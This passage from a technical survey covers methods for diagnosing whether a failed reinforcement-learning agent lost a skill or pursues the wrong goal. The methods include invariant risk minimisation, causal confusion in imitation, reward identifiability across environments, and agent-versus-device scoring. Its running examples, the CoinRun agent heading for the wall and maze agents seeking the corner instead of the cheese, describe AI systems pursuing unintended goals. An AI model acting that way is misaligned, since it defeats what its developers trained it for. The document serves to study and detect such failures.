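Kamath's team also found a weakness that leads to the opposite diagnostic error. They took three environments where IRM finds the shape rule and changed the flip rates slightly, for example from 25 and 10 per cent to 24.5 and 10.5, to imitate the chance variation in a finite sample. No useful rule was then exactly invariant, and the strict linear form of IRM could only predict zero for every input. IRMv1 gave similar results on the original and altered rates when λ was small, but as λ grew it abruptly switched to predicting zero on the altered ones. A tester could therefore conclude that an agent follows nothing consistently when the real problem is too few runs or too large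 a λ. Kamath's team suggests tolerating small departures from invariance, but says that finding a practical way to do this is an open challenge. ICP's statistical test already allows for chance variation.

### When the true feature explains everything

A quarter of the labels in the coloured digits are wrong, which is unusual and helps IRM. Shape can't fully explain these noisy labels, and if a rule uses colour to explain the rest, IRM can detect this when the reliability of colour changes. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that in most data labelled by people, the true features determine the label completely. Earlier experiments had found IRM no better than ERM on coloured digits without the label noise.

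Games often resemble the noiseless case. Suppose an agent picks up an object exactly when it is a coin, and coins usually have a torch beside them. Suppose also that a rule gives 1 point for a coin and 0.5 for each torch, and predicts a pickup at 0.75 points or more. As long as there is never more than one torch, the rule makes no mistakes in any environment, however often torches and coins appear together. No other rule can do better, so it counts as invariant, and adding more environments of this kind would not rule it out. But two torches without a coin score 1 point, and the rule wrongly predicts a pickup. A tester who relied on this rule would have recorded torches as part of the agent's goal.

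Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours features that carry as little information as possible. The score with torches can be 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, while a score based on the coin alone can only be 0 or 1. Both predict the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck selects the simpler coin score. Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariance with a bottleneck works for linear classification whether or not the true features determine the label, provided those features take the same range of values in the new environments as in training. They also prove that no method can guarantee success without that condition.

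Some agents pursue two goals, like the maze agent that pursued both the cheese and the top right corner. If one goal is enough to explain all the recorded choices, the repair's preference for simple features could remove the other from the diagnosis.

### Features that never vary and environments nobody recorded

No choice of penalty helps if the spurious feature is equally reliable in every environment. Splitting CoinRun's original training levels into ten environments would leave the wall as good a predictor as the coin in all ten.

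Grunenwald and colleagues measured how much variation IRM needs, using their planted text cues. They kept a cue's average agreement with the label at 85 per cent and gradually widened the gap in agreement between the two training environments. With no gap, IRM reduced to ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and wider gaps generally gave better results. A tester who thinks to vary the coin's position can therefore get useful data by moving it in only some levels, provided the share of levels with a moved coin differs between batches.

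The records also have to show which environment each example came from. If somebody pools the two training environments of the coloured digits without those labels, the result is one dataset where colour is right 85 per cent of the time. One could try to recover the environments by training an ordinary model and separating the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. If that model relied on colour, the split works well because colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both. If the model relied on shape, the split makes shape look unstable and colour stable, and IRM would then keep colour. Using the inferred environments therefore means guessing which feature the first model used, which is close to what the tester wanted to find out.

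Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that the problem has no solution when the cause of a spurious correlation is unrecorded and has no proxy in the data. They tested two methods that look for misleading examples without group labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased model to find them. Their average scores were 0.58 and 0.57, against 0.57 for ERM. Both methods still relied on group labels, which Tan's team used to choose the methods' settings.

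For agents, the practical answer is to record everything about how each level was made, including the generator's settings and random seed. This takes almost no effort in a game but may be impossible for an agent already deployed.

### When the guarantees hold

Despite these failures, the mathematical guarantees behind invariance still hold under certain conditions. A tester can sometimes arrange those conditions, especially in a simulator.

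| Method | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with linear features (Rosenfeld) | The predictor uses only true features | More environments than spurious features, with enough variety between them |
| Full IRM (Kamath) | Whatever is invariant in training is invariant in every environment of the family | Finitely many possible inputs, and probabilities that depend on the environment's settings through an analytic function |
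| IRM with a bottleneck (Ahuja) | Success on linear classification | True features keep to the range of values seen in training |
| MRI-v1 (Huh and Baidya) | A linear predictor drops every spurious feature | The same mix of labels in every environment, and more environments than spurious features |

An analytic function's values over any short interval determine its values everywhere else. If the only setting is the share of levels with the coin beside the wall, every probability changes linearly with that share and is therefore analytic, so the condition holds. Almost any two different shares are then enough for full IRM, but the proof for the linear form that underlies IRMv1 needs a continuous range of settings. The guarantees also assume unlimited data from each environment.

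Even when every condition is met, there may be more than one invariant predictor. Kamath's team give an example with two. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, but its loss reaches 0.50 in some others. IRM selects the second. If a diagnosis turns up two stable features, it makes sense to report both and build a level that separates them.

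### The empirical record

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known test of these methods, and used it to compare nine training methods on seven image collections. Each collection contains several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest, trying twenty random choices of settings for each method and held-out environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

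Carefully tuned ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods in a comparison of nine methods that all had the same networks and tuning budget. ERM also scored between 0.8 and 2 points higher than the best published results on four of the collections. Some of that margin probably came from better networks, since most earlier work on two of these collections used a smaller one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also showed how much the results depend on the way a researcher chooses the settings. A researcher can choose them with held-out data from the training environments, by leaving out one training environment at a time, or with data from the test environment. They do not consider the last method valid for benchmarking, but Arjovsky's team used it to choose IRM's settings for the coloured digits. When Kamath's team chose the settings using only the training environments, the selected network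 did worse on the test images than always predicting zero. A tester who does not know the agent's goal likewise has no correct answers to tune λ against.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results are disappointing because penalties like IRM's raise the training error so much that accuracy falls in both old and new environments. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training error. That may help on ordinary photographs, but on the coloured digits it would exclude the shape rule, which the penalty is meant to find, because that rule makes more training errors than the colour rule.

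DomainBed also does not directly test what IRM is for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, changing the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. We would expect IRM to tie with ERM on datasets where no feature's link to the label changes.

Even the coloured digits can mislead, because the same method can look fragile or robust depending on which environments the benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examines the usual version, where colour points to the right label in two environments and to the wrong one in the third. Standard methods score well when the held-out environment is one of the first two and badly when it is the third, so averaging over the three hides the failure. Adding a fourth environment where colour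 points to the right label leaves the gap in place, but adding one where it points to the wrong label mostly removes it, because training then always includes a reversed environment.

Two studies from 2026 reach quite different conclusions about text. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on documents from two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes, where the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. They reversed this imbalance in the test data and measured accuracy on the group where each classifier did worst. ERM averaged 0.57 across three datasets and IRM averaged 0.59, a difference well within the variation between runs. Discarding examples until the label was equally common in both sources averaged 0.65, the best of the eighteen methods compared.

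Grunenwald's team, by contrast, found large gains for IRM with both their planted cues and a naturally occurring correlation. For the natural correlation, they used biographies in which gender predicted profession 99 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, and reversed the link in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43 per cent and IRM 79 per cent, and IRM did better on every pair.

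The results probably differ because of the environments. Grunenwald's team built theirs so that the strength of the cue varied while the labels stayed balanced. In Tan's data, the source predicts the label about 80 per cent of the time, which lets a network satisfy IRM by detecting the environment. Grunenwald's team cites earlier work on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) that fits this explanation. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built them to vary a known bias. Grunenwald's team also trained only a linear layer, which rules out the more elaborate non-linear solutions.

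The results also show the downside of a strong penalty when the cue carries some meaning. The names of two actors were inserted into film reviews, one usually into positive reviews and the other usually into negative ones. The middle column gives the average drop in accuracy when a misleading name appears.

| Training | Drop from a misleading name | Overall test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18.6 points | 73.9% |
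| IRM, λ = 10 | 14.6 points | 74.5% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 4.9 points | 70.4% |

The last drop somewhat understates the effect of the names, because their opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel. The same method on the same data would therefore list the actors' names as an important feature or a minor one, depending on λ. A tester should report results for a range of λ and distrust any feature that appears at only one value.

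### A bad representation or a bad use of it

Accuracy alone is not enough to tell why a method failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan et al., 2022) divides a network into a representation (the features its earlier layers compute) and a classifier that turns those features into an answer. It then splits the error in a new environment into four parts by refitting only the classifier.

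| Part of the error | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Underfitting | The network's error in the training environments |
| Poor representation | The extra error that remains after refitting the classifier on the new environment |
| Misalignment | The further error when one refitted classifier has to serve old and new environments together |
| Poor classifier | The further error of the original classifier in the new environment |

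Suppose these four measurements give total errors of 5, 8, 10 and 40 per cent. The parts are then 5, 3, 2 and 30 points. Most of the failure therefore comes from the original classifier, and the features contain nearly all the information needed for the task.

The team found that the main failure depended on the dataset. On a version of the coloured digits, the features were good enough to separate the classes within each environment, but the classifier usually did not work in new environments. On Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, the representation was the main problem for the networks that did well. The team then froze the features of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only the classifier. The error at the test hospital was 7.7 per cent with ERM and 8.1 per cent with IRM, compared with 6.2 per cent for a classifier that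 also used the test hospital's labels. A network trained from scratch had an error of 28.7 per cent, so good features helped far more than an invariance penalty.

The division between representation and classifier closely resembles the one between skill and goal. A poor representation is like a lost skill, and a poor classifier is like intact skills put to the wrong use. Langosco's CoinRun agent partly supports this comparison, because its policy and its value estimator favoured different proxies while using nearly the same features.

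But the division between representation and last-layer failures does not match the division between capability and goal failures in at least two cases. If Trinh's team are right that the CoinRun agent's internal features do not represent the coin, refitting the last layer would not make the agent fetch coins. The method of Galstyan and colleagues would then classify this as a representation failure, although it is the standard example of a goal failure. In the second case, an agent has the coin as its goal but expects to find it at the wall. It could have excellent features and still fail at the last layer, so the method would not distinguish its false belief from a wrong goal.

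The method also needs the correct answer for every input in the new environment. An image of a lymph node has a correct label, but the best action on a CoinRun screen depends on the goal and on what the agent can do next. Good features for seeing a ledge also do not ensure that the agent can time the jump. Refitting an agent's last layer would therefore mean training it to do the intended task over whole levels, which is the earlier tuning test with most of the network frozen.

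## Applying invariance to an agent's actions and to its goal

An invariance method looks for the causes of a chosen target. For a failed agent, the obvious target is the action, because the records contain it, and its causes are the features the agent responds to. To get from those features to a goal, the tester has to change the target and look for a single reward that would explain the agent's behaviour in every environment.

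### What a frozen policy responds to

A trained network that no longer changes meets the central assumption of ICP automatically. ICP requires that nothing interfere with the target's own mechanism, and here the mechanism is the network:

```
in every environment:   action = policy(observation)
```

As long as nobody retrains the network, the relation between its action and its full observation is the same in every level, whether the agent has lost a skill, has the wrong goal or holds a false belief. For a network with memory, the full observation is everything it has received so far in the run. Testing for this invariance therefore can't distinguish between these failures.

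Smaller sets of features are more informative. Suppose the positions of the coin and the wall both vary between batches of levels. If the wall's position predicts the action equally well in every batch, and adding the coin's position never improves the prediction, the agent probably ignores the coin.

With a simulator, the tester can check this directly by taking one screen, moving only the coin, and comparing the network's action probabilities before and after. The same test works for the wall. Testing all four combinations of old and new positions is useful because an agent might respond to the coin only when no wall is in sight. The edited screens should be ones the game could have produced, because a network's response to an impossible screen may have little to do with how it plays.

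If only records of the agent's behavior are available, the tester has to train a model to predict the agent's actions and then find out which features the model uses. This is imitation learning, which people normally use to copy an expert, and it has a well-known problem.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking very well from this light, but it drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after the brake has been pressed. The same network drives well when trained with the dashboard covered.

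De Haan's team reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the imitator also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network design, and every imitator predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. Yet the imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

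The team also reprinted figures from Wang and colleagues, who had trained imitators to drive in a realistic video game.

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the car's past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Does not see them | 0.99 | 269 | 3.4 |

A tester who models a suspect agent from its records faces the same problem as these imitators. The model can predict held-out records accurately without using the features the agent uses, so a better check is to let the model act in the environment and see whether it ends up where the agent does.

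The example also shows that relying on a spurious feature is not enough for a goal failure. The car that waits for its brake light fails to brake, which is a capability failure because the car is not skilfully pursuing some other outcome. The CoinRun agent also relies on a spurious feature, but its failure is a goal failure because it competently crosses the level and reaches the end.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act from any subset of the features. During training, a random mask hides some features, and the network also receives the mask, so it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. They then run some of these policies in the environment, record the total reward of each, and fit a regression that scores every feature by how much its presence increases reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes within tens of runs.

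The team first compressed each Atari screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and dropped the planted symbol. The method works less well when each number mixes several features. When the team mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

To diagnose an agent, the tester should score each mask by how closely its policy matches the suspect agent's actions, rather than by reward. A policy that uses the coin would earn more reward than the suspect agent but would describe that agent poorly. De Haan's team used a similar method, which finds the situations where the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. It failed on the Atari games, and the team suspects that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. That would matter less in a diagnosis, where agreement is the goal and the tester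 can query a frozen network as often as they like.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later pointed out three limits of the earlier method: the misleading features were planted, the number of subsets grows exponentially, and the learner needs access to the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only the ability to choose the starting state, which a level builder always has. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides a feature that influences the expert. The method may keep some features that don't, so a tester's list of suspects may be too long. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where people look to guide an imitator, still describes causal confusion as common.

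### Imitation with invariant features

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use several environments to avoid the trap without further access to the expert. They assume that each observation combines a shared part, which determines the expert's action, with noise that behaves differently in each environment. Their method, ICIL, learns to separate the two. It trains the shared features so that a classifier cannot use them to identify which environment a record came from, and so that they carry as little information as possible about the noise. The two parts together must still predict the next observation. A further term keeps the imitator close to situations the expert visited.

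The researchers tested ICIL on hospital records, using it to predict whether clinicians would put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator. Each environment held 2,000 patients. The researchers added a variable that matched the clinicians' decision with a probability of 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. The opposite of this variable therefore predicted the decision well in training but poorly in the test environment, much like colour in the coloured digits.

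Four standard imitation methods matched the clinicians' decisions 78.3 to 79.4 per cent of the time in the test environment. Adding the IRM penalty did not help overall, with matches of 76.6 to 79.1 per cent. ICIL reached 85.5 per cent. ICIL also consistently did best in four control tasks and games, where the IRM penalty mostly made training less stable.

But ICIL could badly mislead a tester, because it discards features that reveal which environment a record came from. It therefore assumes that whatever drives the action has the same distribution in every environment. Suppose a tester compares ordinary CoinRun levels with levels where the coin has moved, and the agent follows the coin. The coin's position then reveals which batch a screen came from, so ICIL may discard it. ICP and IRM don't have this problem in principle, because they compare how the action depends on a feature, not how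 often each value of the feature occurs. ICIL is better suited to batches that differ only in things the agent should ignore, such as lighting or background art.

### Why a stable response is not yet a goal

Even a perfect list of the features an agent responds to would not determine its goal. In an ordinary level, an agent that always presses right presses the same buttons as one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end. We can distinguish them by putting a wall across the direct route, as in the earlier test for a habit.

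Such a wall changes the level's dynamics, or how actions lead from one situation to the next. A competent agent then changes its actions but keeps its goal. A mouse seeking the cheese may go up from a square in one maze and right from the same square in another. A search for a fixed link between position and action would find none there, but the same reward explains the mouse's behaviour in both mazes.

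This is compatible with the network being a fixed function, because the observation shows the maze as well as the mouse:

```
policy in maze e (position)  =  network(picture of maze e, position)
```

A single frozen network therefore gives a different policy, or mapping from positions to actions, for every maze, but only if the change is visible in its input. If someone secretly swapped the left and right buttons, a network without memory would still press the same button for the same picture, whatever its goal.

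### What one environment leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the answer is never unique, one of which they call representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. More experiments can't remove this ambiguity, but it matters little except for the constant reward, which a tester has to exclude.

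The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, matters for diagnosis. It arises when two different rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x might be rewarding, or another square, y, might also be worth a little, with the agent passing through it whenever that adds no steps. Other mazes can distinguish these possibilities. In one of them, the agent chooses y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its value compares with that of x.

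*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly which differences in reward cannot be detected under a single set of dynamics. The reward can differ in situations the agent never enters, or it can include an early bonus for reaching a situation and an equal penalty later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough to identify the reward, and that some environments narrow it down more than others.

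A small example shows how a second environment helps. A mouse stands at a fork and chooses the left or right branch. Passing the cheese is worth *c* to it and reaching the corner is worth *k*. The mouse usually takes the better branch but not always, according to this rule:

```
log( P(left) / P(right) )  =  worth of left branch − worth of right branch
```

The cheese and the corner stay where they are, and only the walls change.

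| | Left branch leads to | Right branch leads to | Log odds of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | Cheese, then corner | Nothing | c + k |
| Maze 2 | Cheese | Corner | c − k |
| Maze 3 | Corner | Nothing | k |

In maze 1, the mouse goes left in 95 per cent of runs. The log odds are 2.94, so *c* + *k* = 2.94. A mouse that wants only the cheese (*c* = 2.94, *k* = 0) fits this result perfectly, and so does one that wants only the corner (*c* = 0, *k* = 2.94). More runs in maze 1 would not separate *c* from *k*.

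In maze 2, the first of these mice would go left 95 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent. If the tester sees the mouse go left 5 per cent of the time, then *c* − *k* = −2.94, and the only solution is a value of 2.94 for the corner and zero for the cheese. If the tester sees it go left 20 per cent of the time, the cheese is worth 0.78 and the corner 2.17, so the mouse pursues both.

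We can check the result in maze 3, where a mouse that wants only the corner should also go left 95 per cent of the time. If the mouse splits its choices evenly instead, no values of *c* and *k* fit all three mazes. The mouse may be unable to find its way in maze 3, or it may want different things in different mazes.

Amin and Singh prove that a tester with complete control over the dynamics needs few experiments. The tester pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay where it is or jump to the other square in the pair. Its choice shows which one it values more. One experiment can test all the pairs, and the preferred squares are paired again in the next, so six experiments find the best of 64 squares and six more find the worst. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds seven times gives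 each square's value to within 1 per cent of the range between the worst and the best.

Nobody could build such an environment for a mouse that only knows how to walk through corridors. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a tester who can only add and remove walls. They show that the tester's strategy is nearly optimal if each new maze is chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the agent was observed in only one maze, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) similarly cycle through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then choose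 the ones that should reduce the remaining uncertainty. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations they needed.

### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn the idea behind the fork example into a general theorem. Their agents maximise reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their actions varied. In the fork example, λ was 1. Such an agent takes each action some of the time and prefers better ones by a definite margin, so its action probabilities carry more information than its favourite action alone.

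In a single environment, one can choose any function *v*, giving the long-run value of each situation *s*, and calculate a reward that produces exactly the observed policy π:

```
reward(s, a)  =  λ log π(a | s)  +  v(s)  −  γ · (average v of the next situation)
```

Here *a* is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. In a maze with 25 squares, the tester can pick 25 numbers freely, because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it leads to, and the policy alone does not separate the two.

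A second environment with different dynamics changes where actions lead but not their rewards. The formula must give the same reward in both environments, which yields one equation for each combination of situation and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the dynamics differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, apart from an added constant.

Finding that no reward fits both policies is useful. With 25 squares and four actions, there are 100 equations but only 50 unknown values, one of which always stays free. Two policies must therefore satisfy 51 conditions to share any reward, and an agent that behaves erratically in one maze will almost certainly violate some of them. Because real estimates contain errors, the tester has to judge whether the best common reward fits badly rather than require an exact fit. Small errors in the estimated policies can also produce large errors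 in the reward if the two mazes are very similar.

By the same equations, if an agent acts out of pure habit, behaving identically in two sufficiently different environments, the only common reward is λ log π(a | s) plus a constant. This reward depends on the action, not on where it leads. For the agent that always presses right, the method would therefore return a reward for pressing right, and a reward for reaching the end would not fit.

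That result is meaningful only if the agent could see that the dynamics had changed. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that two grids were enough to recover the reward when they differed only in how often a move went astray, with a setting of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. A frozen network that cannot see this difference would act the same in both grids. The method would then classify its behaviour as a habit, even if the agent had been trying to reach the corner. Varying visible walls is safer, provided that training included many layouts.

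Rolland and colleagues also give an easy way to check the condition on the environments. The tester arranges the two sets of dynamics in one matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. For *n* situations, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2*n* − 1. This calculation needs no data from the agent, so the tester can do it before running anything.

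They also prove that if some part of the situation changes in a way that depends only on its own past, such as the wind in an outdoor grid, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Adding a bonus for a north wind to the reward would not change the agent's behaviour, because the agent cannot influence the wind.

This applies to the displaced coin. A reward for reaching the coin is the same in every level only if the situation includes the coin's position, which the agent cannot change. No experiment can therefore show whether the agent gets a bonus just for being in a level where the coin is high up, but a diagnosis doesn't depend on knowing this. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition under which every reward that fits the observed environments also predicts optimal behaviour in a new one. In their windy grid, with 400 situations, observing experts under four wind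 patterns was enough to predict optimal behaviour under others, although the reward itself remained ambiguous.

Limiting the possible rewards also makes the reward easier to identify. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. When Rolland et al. assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, it became fully identifiable. A tester can limit the rewards in the same way by listing candidate goals, such as the coin and the wall, and giving each one a weight. If the real goal is missing from the list, however, the method may still return weights for the listed goals.

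### An invariance penalty for rewards

These theorems assume a small number of situations and known dynamics. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) instead adds IRM's penalty to methods that learn a reward with a neural network. It treats each expert as a different environment. It assumes that all the experts do the same task nearly optimally but have their own preferences, such as a favourite route. If one expert supplies most of the demonstrations, ordinary reward learning can mistake that expert's route for part of the task.

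In the simplest version of the method, the reward is a weighted sum of learned features. For each expert, the penalty is the squared difference between the average features along the expert's paths and those along the paths the model predicts. These penalties are all small only if the same weights suit every expert, so they favour features that explain what the experts have in common.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried this in a grid where three groups of experts took different routes from the bottom left corner to the top right, and one route was much more common than the others. Without the penalty, the learned reward fit the recorded routes too closely. With it, the reward accounted for the different routes and would be easier to reuse if someone added an obstacle.

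They then learned rewards from ten demonstrations for each of five simulated robots. To test these rewards, they altered the robots' body masses, trained agents from scratch on the learned rewards, and scored the agents by the true reward. The table gives the averages for one of the three reward-learning methods they tried. The smoothness penalty is a common alternative that stops the reward from changing abruptly.

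| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small and results varied a lot between runs. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, which is a weak imitation of experts with different preferences. The main obstacle for a tester is that the best weight for the penalty varied from robot to robot. Ovinnikov's team could compare candidate weights using the true reward, but a tester who had the agent's true reward would not need the method.

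How the tester divides the data also matters. If they pooled several copies of an agent, trained with different random seeds, and treated each copy as an expert, the penalty would favour what the copies share and play down what is peculiar to each, including a wrong goal that only one of them has. For a diagnosis, the environments should instead be batches of levels played by the same agent. Ovinnikov and colleagues allow this, since they also list different dynamics and starting positions as valid ways to divide the data.

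More data may not make an ordinary learned reward safe. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which programs learned rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. Even after many comparisons, the programs confused causes with things that merely accompanied them.

### When the agent may not be competent

All these ways of inferring a reward assume that the agent is competent. Amin and Singh's agent acts optimally, Cao's and Rolland's agents act optimally apart from their bonus for variety, and Ovinnikov's experts are nearly optimal. A diagnosis cannot take this for granted, because an agent with a capability failure meets none of these conditions. The tester must therefore know that the agent is competent before inferring its goal, but cannot judge its competence without knowing that goal.

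The fork shows what goes wrong. The table gives the values a tester would infer from mazes 1 and 2 for five mice.

| The mouse | Left in maze 1 | Left in maze 2 | Inferred worth of cheese | Inferred worth of corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the corner and is skilled | 95% | 5% | 0 | 2.94 |
| Wants the corner but chooses at random half the time | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0 | 0.97 |
| Wants the cheese but cannot detect it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
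| Wants the corner but confuses left and right | 5% | 95% | 0 | −2.94 |
| Wants the cheese but believes it is in the corner | 95% | 5% | 0 | 2.94 |

Random clumsiness makes the preference look weaker but does not change its direction. Blindness to the cheese looks like indifference, and a systematic error looks like a dislike of the corner. The mouse with the false belief gets the same result as the mouse with the wrong goal. In every row a single reward fits both mazes perfectly, so the check for a common reward finds no problem. Rolland and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann on how different combinations of goal and incompetence explain the same behaviour.

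The tests of what the agent responds to are unaffected, since they assume nothing about its skill. If moving the coin never changes the action probabilities, the agent is not using the coin in those screens, whatever the reason. A poor fit also remains informative. If no single reward comes close to explaining the agent's behaviour in two mazes, the agent lacks at least one of three things: competence, a single goal, or a correct picture of both mazes. That rules out the simplest form of goal failure but does not distinguish a lost skill from a goal that varies between mazes.

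The inferred reward then depends on an assumption. If the agent is competent in these levels and understands them correctly, it is pursuing the corner. The control levels described earlier can test part of this assumption, because they test a skill where the rival goals call for the same behaviour. A mouse that confuses left and right would fail a control with both the cheese and the corner on the left. The tester can then infer the reward using only levels that need the skills the agent has shown. These controls would not expose the mouse that expects the cheese in the corner, since it passes any test where the cheese is there.

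From this, the tester can infer the agent's goal on the levels it can handle. Suppose the agent pursues the coin wherever the pits are narrow but falls into the wide ones. The tester can learn almost nothing about its goal from its behaviour among the wide pits, and has to assume that the goal carried over from the narrow ones. This is also an invariance assumption. It is reasonable if only the pits have changed, but it can be wrong, since some maze agents pursued the cheese in some parts of a maze and the corner in others.

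## Scoring whether behaviour is aimed at an outcome

A tester who knows neither the agent's goal nor its competence can first ask whether any goal at all predicts what the agent does after the shift. If one does, the agent has kept some skill, even if it now uses that skill for a different goal. If none does, the leading explanation is that the agent has lost a skill. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, but each can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

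### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to explain the path a system takes. One treats the system as a device, which reacts to its current input by a fixed rule, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". The other treats it as an agent, which chooses actions that lead to some goal. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. For a network that plays the board game Go well, the device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description can be as short as "its goal is to win".

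The calculation averages over many candidates of each kind:

```
p_agent(path)    =  Σ over goals R     weight(R) · p(path | R)
p_device(path)   =  Σ over devices d   weight(d) · p(path | d)

P(agent | path)  =  p_agent(path) / ( p_agent(path) + p_device(path) )
```

The last line treats agents and devices as equally likely beforehand. Both can make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so an agent that makes mistakes can still count as an agent. Langosco and colleagues, in their definition of a goal failure, count behaviour as goal-directed if p_agent is higher on average than p_device.

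The test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid, with paths generated by simple rules instead of by trained agents. In the goal failure, the goal had moved, but the path led straight to its old position. In the capability failure, the path began somewhere unfamiliar and wandered at random for 50 steps, unless it met the one route the policy had memorised. Every reachable square was a candidate goal. An explanation's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

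| Path | Cost as agent | Cost as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal failure | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Success wherever the goal is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

All four verdicts are right, but 0.0674 is less decisive than it looks. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × log 4 = 69.3, so neither explanation predicts the wandering better than chance. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with a probability of 0.08. A tester should therefore also check the negative log-probability of the behaviour under each explanation. If neither explanation predicts the behaviour better than chance, it is erratic, whereas a low value under the device explanation suggests a habit.

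Real failures are often more orderly than a random walk. Orseau and colleagues also scored several other paths in a grid with four coloured balloons as the only candidate goals:

| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
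| Heads for one balloon, then another; one goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path; the goal may change | 64.5 | 30.3 |

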